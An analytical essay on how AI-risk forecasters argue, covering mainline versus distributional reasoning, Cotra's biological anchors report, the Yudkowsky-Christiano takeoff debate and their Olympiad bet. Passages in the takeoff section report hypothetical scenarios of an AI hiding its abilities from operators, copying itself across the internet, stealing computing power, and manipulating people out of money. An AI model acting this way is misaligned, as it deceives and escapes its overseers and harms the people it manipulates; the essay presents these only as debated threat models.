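The record mostly supports him. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed such long games would require fundamentally new methods, mainly hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets goals and another carries them out. Instead, OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing method for learning by trial and error, on a very large scale. After the system beat the world champions, OpenAI described scale as the fundamental improvement it had needed. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also calls it surprising that systems became superhuman at Dota 2 and StarCraft, another long strategy game, without the hierarchical method.

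*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the champions, Team OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing.

However, the developers had also removed some of the requirements. The system could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It bought items in an order set by hand-written rules, and it received the state of the game as data, so it didn't have to interpret the screen. When OpenAI tried training with up to 25 characters, the system didn't learn the new ones quickly enough to reach professional level before the match.

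The two aids also mattered. One was to randomise details such as the characters' health and speed during training, so that the system learned to cope with unfamiliar situations. The other was to reward it for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold. Berner and colleagues describe these rewards as important for successful training. When OpenAI rewarded an earlier one-against-one system only for winning or losing, that system learned about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, below its usual level.

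Even with those limits, the example supports Shah's point that someone who gave each ability on his list a modest probability and multiplied them would have been much too pessimistic. Shah explains this by saying that the abilities were compatible and easier to achieve together than people thought. It's also possible that some of them were never necessary for winning. We can't tell from the match result which explanation is right, but in both cases the multiplied probability would have been too low.

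Vaniver and Shah each picked an example that suited his argument, and we can't infer from two such examples how often desirable features conflict. A forecaster has to look at the particular features of AI systems to find out.

### How far the objection reaches

The objection is strongest when a forecast depends on somebody finding a solution. Whether alignment goes well depends partly on facts about the world, such as whether training tends to produce systems with acceptable goals, and a forecaster can be wrong about those in either direction. But it also depends on which proposal developers adopt after researchers have compared many. Developers will adopt one that looks good, and that proposal is more likely than the others to have flaws that nobody noticed. Shah's defence works well for the facts about the world, but even a forecaster with no general bias towards optimism still has reason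 to be suspicious of the chosen proposal.

The objection doesn't show how large the resulting error is. Vaniver thought that leaving even one extra parameter free could let a person believe in a 5% chance of doom when the true figure was 100%. That is possible, but it depends on the parameter. Shah noted that combining all the most hopeful features would give a chance of doom near zero, and that his own estimate was much higher, so he was evidently not reasoning that way. He also argued that loose constraints mislead people in the direction they already lean, making it easier for optimists to imagine a solution and for pessimists to imagine that there is none. Vaniver agreed that people may think this way but said it doesn't hold mathematically, since removing a constraint can't eliminate a solution that exists.

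Asking for one concrete hopeful world is a fair test, and Soares's request for such a story shows how it can work. Shah offered a document he had written a couple of years earlier and still broadly endorsed. A reader objected that the story depended on tools for looking inside AI systems. The reader thought these tools might reveal that a system planned to kill everyone, but not give developers a lasting way to fix the problem. Shah agreed that the document didn't address this, and had already said it barely touched on the mechanisms of intelligence, where he thought the real disagreement lay. The concrete story had helped the reader find a missing step within one exchange. But a missing step is less damaging than a contradiction, because someone may still fill it in.

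Passing the test wouldn't establish the probability either. Vaniver asked how someone who has worked out a few worlds in detail can get from those to a probability over all the worlds she hasn't examined. Shah had no complete answer and doubted that anyone did. He said that people have to leave things out, and that checking some details catches some contradictions. Someone who argues from a mainline has the same difficulty, because Vaniver's own hypotheses specify only a few variables, and the ones left open can also contain unnoticed contradictions.

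## Can the two sides hold the same beliefs and still seem to disagree?

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, agree about every probability that matters. They have written their beliefs down in one table, with invented figures.

| Path | How likely it is | Chance that it ends badly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pulls far ahead | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| A few companies race each other closely | 20% | 40% | 8% |
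| Governments agree to slow development | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Progress stalls for decades | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| AI spreads gradually through the economy | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |

The products add up to 39%. A journalist asks them both where AI is heading. Anna describes the most likely path, in which one company pulls far ahead and things end badly. Ben says there is a 39% chance of a bad end, so things will probably turn out all right. Readers would think the two disagree, even though they would accept all the same bets.

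Anna's arithmetic is correct. Each of the five paths can end well or badly, which makes ten combinations, and the one she described is the most likely, at 24%. The second most likely, at 19%, is that governments slow development and things go well. But the good endings add up to 61%, and she left them out of her answer.

The two answers invite several misreadings:

- Anna's listeners may think she puts the chance of a bad end at 80%, or at least above half.
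- A critic may think he can dispose of her worry by showing that no company will pull far ahead. If he is right, the other four paths still give 15/70, or about 21%.
- Ben's listeners may think he sees a moderate risk whatever happens. If one company did pull far ahead, his figure would jump to 80%.
- They may also think he has no concrete picture of the future, when he has five.

The journalist could have cleared this up by asking Anna for her total and Ben for his most likely path. Dates cause similar confusion, since the most likely year for AI's arrival and the median year can be far apart.

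### Sure of the ending, unsure of the path

A third researcher, Carla, has no idea who will build the first superhuman AI or how quickly it will improve. Her table, also invented, gives a probability for each of ten paths.

| Who builds it | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| An American company | 10% | 10% |
| A Chinese company | 10% | 10% |
| A government | 10% | 10% |
| Several groups at about the same time | 10% | 10% |
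| Someone working from freely available models | 10% | 10% |

Suppose someone thinks there are ten possible paths, each with a 10% chance of happening, and that each ends badly 95% of the time. Her total probability of a bad outcome is 10 × 10% × 95% = 95%. If a journalist asks for her mainline, the one scenario she expects, she has to say she doesn't have one, and he may record her as undecided.

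If she tells one of the ten stories to make her view vivid, a critic may object that it has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, and she agrees. If he proves that it can't happen, she rescales the probabilities of the other nine and her total is still 95%. If he proves instead that this path would certainly end well, her total falls only to 85.5%.

A sympathetic listener can make the opposite mistake and treat Carla's ten figures as ten separate reasons for pessimism, when she may have based them all on one assumption, that nobody can control a system much smarter than themselves. If she is only 80% sure of that assumption, and would put the risk on every path at 10% if it were false, her total should be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

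How sure someone is about the path is therefore independent of how sure they are about the outcome. Carla doesn't think any one path is the most likely, but she is nearly sure of the outcome. Someone else could be 90% sure that one company will pull far ahead and still think the outcome is a coin toss.

The probability of a path limits the probability of an ending only when the description of the path includes that ending. Anna gives 24% to "one company pulls far ahead and it ends badly", so she must give at least 24% to a bad end. If someone gives 1% to a long, detailed story that ends badly, they must give at least 1% to a bad end, so their probability of a bad end could still be almost anything.

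### The biological anchors report

In her table, Carla spreads her credence over the paths as evenly as she can, and she still sounds very sure of herself. A wider distribution may therefore not be the more modest one, though people often treat it that way. An argument about when advanced AI would arrive depended partly on this point.

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) tried to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She asked how much computation developers would need to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody could measure that, so she made six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below are numbers of arithmetic operations and come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report.

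| Anchor | Central estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A network with the brain's processing power, learning from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A network with the brain's processing power, learning from medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A network with the brain's processing power, learning from long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
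| What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these suggest | – | 10% |

A task counts as short if the data needed to tell whether a change to the system helped would take a person up to about 17 minutes to process, medium if it would take up to about 12 days, and long if it would take up to about 32 years. Cotra then forecast when a developer could afford each amount of computation, given falling prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and chose 2050 as a round figure for the median.

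This is an almost purely distributional argument. The highest and lowest central estimates differ by a factor of ten trillion, and no anchor gets more than 30% of the weight.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with real and imaginary forecasters. He thought Cotra's distribution was in the wrong place, and that making it wider wouldn't help.

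He argues that the date AGI arrives depends on three quantities: how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They can't get the other two from the brain, because an AI system will use computation very differently. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. If the comparison with the brain is irrelevant, averaging six versions of it gives another irrelevant number.

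His historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would match the brain's processing power by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Moravec was nearly right about the computers, which reached his figure in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. In the dialogue, his imagined Open Philanthropy asks how he can know this if the report contains no information about timing. He grants that the objection is partly fair and separates the two claims. He considers the biological estimate uninformative on its own terms, and his own model of AI, which doesn't use that estimate, leads him to expect earlier dates.

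Yudkowsky advises people to look for a model that makes narrow predictions and, if they can't find one, to express their uncertainty as a distribution. But he adds that such a distribution describes their ignorance. Someone who knows more may be justified in using a narrower one, so a narrow distribution isn't evidence of a mistake.

### Does being less sure mean expecting AI later?

The dialogue also has an imaginary critic, Humbali, who keeps asking Yudkowsky what happens if he's wrong. His argument goes like this:

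1. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Cotra does, so he packs more probability into each year before 2050.
2. A more concentrated distribution is a more confident one.
3. Yudkowsky might be wrong, so he should be less confident and spread his probability out.
4. Spreading it out moves his median later, towards Cotra's.

Yudkowsky replies that this proves too much. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so somebody could guess that it will take about as long again, and spread their credence evenly over the next 100,000 years. That distribution is far more spread out than Cotra's, but it gives AGI only a 1% chance of arriving in the coming millennium, and Humbali admits he would call this overconfident.

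He then falls back to defending only his own estimate, a median of about thirty years, as the least confident view anyone could hold. A later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, which he finds too confident, and an earlier one would mean that it probably will.

The mistake is in the fourth step. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years and a 50% chance of arriving in the ten years after that, spread evenly within each decade. Her median and mean are both ten years. She then decides she was too sure about the later half and spreads that 50% evenly over two hundred years instead of ten. Her median is still ten years, but her mean rises to 57.5 years.

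Humbali is right that there is more room for error on the late side, because AGI can't arrive in the past. This can make the late tail of the distribution much longer without moving the median.

To move the median, a person needs a reason to think her errors run in one direction. Yudkowsky, for example, said he pushes his dates back a little because he has noticed that events tend to take longer than he guesses. He didn't push them towards 2050, since he saw no reason for that year in particular.

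In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander calls a similar error the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Some of Cotra's critics pointed out that no such model can be certain and concluded that everything would stay normal. But the forecast could also be wrong in the dangerous direction.

### Karnofsky's answer

Yudkowsky explicitly said that Open Philanthropy didn't argue like Humbali, and a reply from Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague there, supports this. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way Cotra's report describes, and that the report leaves out factors sure to matter. He still thinks the report is useful for setting loose limits. He reasons that by 2060 developers should be able to afford enormous training runs and will have had forty years to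 solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if they still hadn't built transformative AI. He also lists the probabilities he could understand someone else holding.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | What he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% |

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky guessed from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040. A median of 2040 is compatible with the table, but a median of 2030 isn't, since it would put more than 50% of the probability before 2036. So the two men may have disagreed less about dates than their tone suggested, depending on Yudkowsky's actual median, which he declined to give. Karnofsky also conceded, as Humbali never would have, that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology,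 the report gives them no positive argument for changing their mind.

Karnofsky acknowledges that he leans towards later dates. On most topics he would translate "mildly surprised" into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thinks people who predict something so extraordinary have a burden of proof. Unlike Humbali, he gives a reason for leaning later rather than earlier. But a commenter on his reply pointed out that the burden probably reverses when people decide what to do, because those who assume AI is far off may be unprepared if it comes early.

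His defence also fits some uses of the report better than others. Cotra called her probabilities "a rough central estimate", after weighing reasons to think them too low against reasons to think them too high. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that they had been roughly close to her overall view at the time. She treated them as more than loose limits, so it was reasonable for Yudkowsky to ask why the distribution should be centred on 2050.

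Aside from the argument about modesty, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about AI itself, and neither could have settled that by widening or narrowing his probability distribution. The report can set a latest likely date only if something like the methods of 2020 would work given enough computation. Yudkowsky suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that model. Karnofsky thought that a system not too different from it was a strong contender.

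### An even spread over what?

People have to list the possibilities before they can spread credence evenly over them, and different lists give different probabilities. Humbali mistakenly assumed that humble people could fall back on a single most spread-out distribution.

| The list | Share that goes to doom |
|---|---|
| Doom; no doom | 1/2 |
| Doom; AI that people control; a lasting ban on advanced AI; progress that stops short of it | 1/4 |
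| Extinction; permanent loss of control without extinction; no doom | 2/3 |

Someone who lists *n* outcomes, counts *k* of them as doom, and gives each outcome equal weight will assign doom a probability of *k*/*n*. She can get almost any fraction by splitting or merging entries, without learning anything about AI. Splitting an entry this way changes her beliefs, whereas splitting a hypothesis can change which one counts as her mainline while leaving her beliefs the same.

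Anna and Ben would run into this if they gave every path the same probability. Five paths at 20% each would give a 33% chance of a bad end. If they then split the first path in two, one for an American company and one for a Chinese company, and gave each of the six paths an equal probability, they would get 41%. Carla could divide her paths however she liked and still get 95%, because she thinks they are all equally dangerous.

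The probabilities of different dates depend in the same way on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose somebody is sure that AGI will arrive within a thousand years and knows nothing else. The next ten years get 1% if she spreads her credence evenly over the years, but 33% if she spreads it evenly over three ranges (up to ten years, ten to a hundred, and a hundred to a thousand). Neither spread is the neutral one, since both are even.

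Cotra had to make this kind of choice for the short tasks, which take from one to a thousand seconds. She spread her probability evenly over powers of ten, so tasks of more than a hundred seconds got a third of it. Spreading it evenly over seconds would have given them 90%. Powers of ten are a sensible scale when an estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but choosing that scale is a judgement about the quantity and doesn't follow from ignorance alone.

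Statisticians run into this problem when they use "flat" starting assumptions, which treat every size of effect as equally likely before any data arrive. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), Andrew Gelman notes that real effects in epidemiology typically lie between −1 and 1 on a standard logarithmic scale, so they multiply the odds of a disease by between 0.37 and 2.7. A researcher who starts with an even spread from −10 to 10 gives 90% of her credence to effects outside that range. She has assumed that most effects are enormous when she meant to assume nothing. Gelman prefers to use real prior information to limit the answer.

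Assigning equal probability to every possibility makes sense when there is a reason to treat them alike, as with the faces of a fair die, but there is no such reason for the outcomes of AI development.

### When is a charge of overconfidence fair?

A person is overconfident if she claims more certainty than her evidence supports. Nobody can check her track record at predicting the end of the world, so a critic has to look at how she arrived at her probability.

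Cotra's report shows how someone with a very wide distribution can still be overconfident. Alexander writes that her model and Tom Davidson's later revision of it projected that the effective computation behind AI would grow about 3.6 times a year. According to figures John Crox took from Epoch AI, it grew 10.7 times a year. Most of the gap came from better algorithms, which improved efficiency by about 200% a year, whereas the models had assumed about 30%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part.

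As a result, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now regards as the median. Even the aggressive version of her forecast had a median of 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who called the model overconfident because it used single values instead of distributions for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. Cotra allowed for a ten-trillionfold range in how much computation AI would need but almost none in how fast algorithms would improve.

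This criticism is fair because Hobbhahn identifies which number was stated with too much certainty. It is still provisional about the date of transformative AI, which hasn't arrived. Only the growth rates have been tested so far.

Yudkowsky was right to expect the forecasts to move earlier, but Alexander sees no sign yet of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky thought would make the calculations obsolete. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030. This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim that the whole approach was uninformative. But the model's answer can move by more than a decade depending on the growth rates, which makes it easy for people to get the date they already believed in.

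Someone who argues from a mainline is overconfident if she concludes that a scenario is likely just because it is more likely than any other. Anna would be making this mistake if she believed doom was 80% likely because her most likely scenario ended in it. Carla would be overconfident if her 95% depended on an assumption she was only 80% sure of. It isn't fair to call either of them overconfident just for describing a definite scenario or giving a number far from 50%. A 50% chance of doom is also a strong claim and needs as much support as any other.

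Yudkowsky proposed that people who claim to know roughly when AGI will come should also be able to make bold predictions about the near future. He imagines Open Philanthropy asking why this doesn't apply to him, since he must have a median of his own. He admits that he has one implicitly and that it seems to be well before 2050, but says he hasn't tried to work out the year and thinks naming years does harm. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander noted that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, though he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. Unless Yudkowsky gives a number, critics can't show that he is overconfident about the date, and he can't claim much credit if AGI arrives early.

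## How does the difference play out over takeoff?

On 14 September 2021, at Ngo's request, Yudkowsky read Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and typed his objections into the chatroom as he read. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued until after midnight (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They resumed the following week and again in November. Christiano reasoned from trends across many technologies, while Yudkowsky had a mainline scenario in which life goes on much as usual until AI kills everyone. They spent hours looking for a prediction about the next few years on which they disagreed, and the clearest one they found concerned a mathematics competition.

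### Christiano's criterion

"Slow takeoff" is vague, so Christiano defined it as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5%, about the rate in 2021 |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

His takeoff is slow only next to Yudkowsky's. Christiano himself thought most people would call a four-year doubling the end times.

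His main reason is that before developers have an incredibly intelligent AI, they will have a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as fast. Investors also have a motive to fund the slightly worse one. If a company can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that only transforms the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

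Christiano expects AI research to speed up in the same gradual way. Suppose human researchers double the output of AI systems every year, and AI takes over the research once it works about as fast as they do. If each doubling after that takes half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total. Christiano's scenario therefore also ends in an explosion, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about the years before it.

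The best-known evidence against gradual change is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but have had very little effect on the world, while humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

Christiano accepted that jumps happen, but mostly in areas where few people have been working, such as Go. Small teams had written most Go programs until DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on the problem, and its AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 21 September, Christiano first put DeepMind's later program AlphaZero about five years ahead of the trend, then recalculated and said ten, which he agreed was a lot bigger. He still thought such a jump unlikely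 for powerful AI, because by then companies would have invested trillions of dollars and already made the easy improvements.

### Yudkowsky's mainline

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died within three seconds. He was willing to say that the economy would not double in any four-year period before then.

The economic half of this view is Yudkowsky's belief that regulation limits growth more than a shortage of clever ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the time is spent getting permission to sell it. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless, because nobody will build a city where it would be safe. He said that a company about to end the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved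 it.

Christiano and Cotra thought he was looking at the wrong industries. Housing and healthcare are slow to change, but factories, computer chips, solar panels and data centres face fewer obstacles and would grow first. Christiano granted that some countries might refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that they all would.

The other half is about the technology. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where each round of splitting atoms releases neutrons that cause the next round. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, and grows without limit if it leads to 1.001. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 rounds the first pile has essentially none left and the second has about 22 million, though an engineer would have found the two piles almost identical. He expected that the first AI to cross such a threshold would be a prototype that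 had never earned anyone much money.

### Does 95% of the technology bring 10% of the impact?

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the step from "slightly worse AI" to "almost as much effect". If a powerful AI depends on twenty critical insights, an earlier system with nineteen of them has 95% of the technology but may not have even 10% of the impact. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, lacked one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

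He thought the proportion could break down at several points. The last insight may add far more ability than the others. Extra ability may also have no effect on the world until it passes some threshold. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will wait to act until it can hide everything, because otherwise they would catch it. With self-improvement, a small change can determine whether a system stops improving or improves faster and faster.

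Christiano answered that his claim was about what an earlier system could do, and that he had no strong view about how much of the technology it would contain. He argued that if some AI can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and that earlier AI would have taken off first. He roughly guessed that this time halves every year, so going from a month to a day would take about five years.

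So the Amazon and Bitcoin examples didn't address Christiano's claim, which was about shared abilities rather than shared ideas. But his claim depends on a steady fall in the time AI systems would need to take off unaided, and Yudkowsky denied that the fall would be steady. As Cotra described the disagreement, this time is infinite for early systems, since they would never manage it. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

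Historical examples didn't settle the debate over takeoff, because the two sides drew different lessons from them. In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra about the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, Yudkowsky said that it flew and earlier machines didn't, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying the travel industry. Cotra replied that the first flight did little for travel. By her account, Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but hardly anyone was trying to improve how high machines could fly.

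Each side also said the other's view required a miracle. Yudkowsky said Christiano's view needed AI to spend four years clever enough to double the economy but not clever enough to end the world. Shulman said that a huge leap in algorithms just as AI starts to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle". Both men treated their own picture as the default and asked the other side to justify departing from it.

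Yudkowsky's examples show that a close precursor needn't have much impact, but not how often this happens. Christiano's argument only requires such cases to be rare in fields with heavy investment. To call sudden catastrophe his mainline, Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that AI will be one of the exceptions. He offered the human case as that reason, but Christiano explained it differently.

### A counterexample that looks like a forecast

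Yudkowsky described a way the step could fail, to show that it was invalid. In his scenario, DeepMind uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, including building smaller AIs, and then sets the next version to work on improving itself. Excited by the results, the staff give that version ten times the computing power. It then produces a system that realises humans exist and that it should hide its abilities from them. This system copies itself elsewhere on the internet, steals computing power and eventually becomes superintelligent.

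He then warned that this was one possibility among many. He wrote that readers tend to assume "this exact concrete scenario is the lynchpin of Eliezer's whole worldview", and that even the smallest departure from it would therefore refute him. He was only "exhibiting non-ruled-out models" in which a precursor has 95% of the code but far less than 95% of the effect.

The warning is fair, because one possible case, even an unlikely one, is enough to refute a claim that something must happen. If a critic answers that DeepMind would never hand over ten times the computing power without a safety review, Yudkowsky can change that detail and keep the argument. The critic would have to show that every such story fails, or accept that the step isn't guaranteed and argue that it usually works.

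But Yudkowsky made the warning harder to follow by mixing this kind of story with forecasts. In the same comments, he called ordinary growth followed by sudden death his "mainline view" and said he expected operators to be pleased when an AI learned to avoid actions they disliked. Later he imagined a version of GPT-5 talking hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income, and added that this was not his mainline prediction. He didn't always make clear which events he expected and which he only thought possible.

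Yudkowsky complained in turn that Christiano's side gave no stories at all. He invented a character called Simplicio, who believes that some AI will double the economy in the years before anyone builds a more dangerous one, and asked Simplicio what kind of AI that would be. He left Simplicio without an answer, saying he couldn't write one because the people who hold this view never describe how it would happen.

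### The search for a number

Christiano answered the charge of vagueness by offering to bet on the income from programming assistants, the size of industries, wages, robotics, test scores and the price of computing power, and he invited Yudkowsky to name anything else. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days." His confident beliefs were about what AI does after it becomes very powerful. In effect, he was claiming that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it.

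Christiano and Yudkowsky kept talking past each other in much the same way. Christiano proposed looking for the moment when AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. Yudkowsky asked whether a program that helps design a computer chip would count, and whether the field would have to wait for journal editors to speed up too. Christiano said he meant the overall rate of progress, including bottlenecks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph.

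They then discussed Codex, which OpenAI had just released to help programmers write code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano thought that anyone so open to surprises should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happened.

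He later gave an example of how to score this. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five trends a 20% chance of breaking in some crazy way, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance. If the five are independent, the results favour one of them as follows.

| Trends that break | Whom the result favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Christiano, by 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 | Yudkowsky, by 2 to 1 |
| 2 | Yudkowsky, by almost 10 to 1 |

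Yudkowsky wouldn't have to say which trend would break, only how often trends break. Cotra suggested a bet much like this, on a basket of AI tests. Yudkowsky agreed in broad principle but doubted they could settle the terms. He expected that he and Christiano would both look up how often such trends had broken before and arrive at the same figure, since each thought his own view fitted ordinary reality. If he pointed to a trend of AI passing through the human range ever faster, he imagined Christiano would agree to bet on that trend continuing.

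It's hard to say whether Christiano or Yudkowsky had the wider distribution. Cotra asked how long AI would take to go from below human level to far above it. As she understood them, Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, whereas Yudkowsky's answer across the whole range was "who knows". Yudkowsky was therefore less certain on that question, even though he was the one arguing from a mainline. But Cotra also told him that his view was really the narrower one, because he was more confident that powerful AI would come soon.

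### Each side's complaint

Christiano and Yudkowsky each accused the other of refusing to commit himself, most sharply in the comments they exchanged after the first transcript came out in November.

Yudkowsky had written that people who accept arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano found this condescending and probably wrong. He said that GPT-3 was much closer to his own mainline than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him much. He argued that if Yudkowsky wanted to claim a better record, he should have made predictions in the past and should make some now. Christiano said he was constantly making made-up guesses himself, so he would inevitably look worse in hindsight than someone who only said that certain outcomes wouldn't surprise them.

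Yudkowsky replied that being unsurprised afterwards wasn't enough. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher, for publicly predicting progress like GPT-3, and wanted Christiano to make public predictions too. He argued that if Christiano thought the world was so orderly, Christiano should be able to make some narrow prediction that ordinary skilled forecasters wouldn't.

Yudkowsky also had a deeper objection, which the commenter Gwern had written up as an imaginary interview. A forecaster has a straight-line graph of how well language models predict the next word. Asked when a model will be able to hack computers, or what new ability will appear next, the forecaster can only offer to extend the line. Yudkowsky said this was why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He cared about events such as the Moon landing, and no one could have used a smooth graph of brain size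 to predict when that would happen.

Christiano's argument about track records is stronger. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AlphaGo's victory either. He said that skilled forecasters gave it a 20% chance and that he had not disagreed at the time. If two people would have made the same forecasts, neither can cite the outcome as evidence for his view over the other's. Gwern's objection still stands, though, since a person can predict every graph correctly without knowing which point on it matters. Christiano's offer to bet on jobs and money partly answers this objection, because people care about those things directly.

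On 21 September they did manage to name some signs that would count for one picture or the other before it was too late.

| What people might see | Whose picture it supports | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A company seriously preparing to build a factory that can copy itself, from mining to chips | Christiano's | Yudkowsky |
| Spending on a single AGI project passing $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yudkowsky |
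| Such spending reaching $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 | Yudkowsky |
| AI that seems very smart but adds little value | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| AI as an industry growing slowly | Yudkowsky's | Christiano |
| A big break in how performance improves with the size of a model | Yudkowsky's | Cotra, and Christiano agreed |

To their credit, each man mostly named evidence that would count against his own view. But these were not bets, and neither man had said how likely he thought most of these events were.

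### The Olympiad bet

The bet came out of the November comments. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world's best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, though four is enough in some years. Yudkowsky suspected he was more hopeful than Christiano about AI proving theorems, and said he wouldn't be surprised if an AI won gold in 2024.

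Christiano put that at about 1%, then 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Someone pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus were at about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that figure to "at least 16%". Christiano then went through ten past exam papers and found that a very impressive program might have won gold in more of them than he expected, because it could skip the hardest problems. He raised his estimate to 8%, but kept his 4% for a different claim, that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper.

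In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contestants' time limits. A silver or bronze medal wouldn't count. Christiano put the probability of this at 8%, and after emailing Yudkowsky he treated Yudkowsky's as 16%. They staked credibility rather than money.

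Yudkowsky had first spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, a deadline that would have allowed several more months. Christiano explained in a note on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, that his 8% was for the stricter version.

In the end it didn't matter. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems within the time limits, with former medallists marking its proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had also solved five, with the Olympiad's coordinators marking its proofs. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Manifold's market would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a reader's comment on Christiano's post, it did, "with Paul confirming".

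Christiano's other prediction did better. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule he had written down. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system had solved that year's sixth problem after up to three days of computing, but it failed on the third. Under Christiano's rule, the third was the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

### How much the result is worth

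An observer can work out how far a result should shift their view by dividing the probability one person assigned to it by the probability the other did.

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

If an observer takes the numbers at face value and trusted the two men equally before July 2025, she should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much as Christiano's. If she had trusted Christiano's forecasts four times as much as Yudkowsky's, she should now trust them only twice as much.

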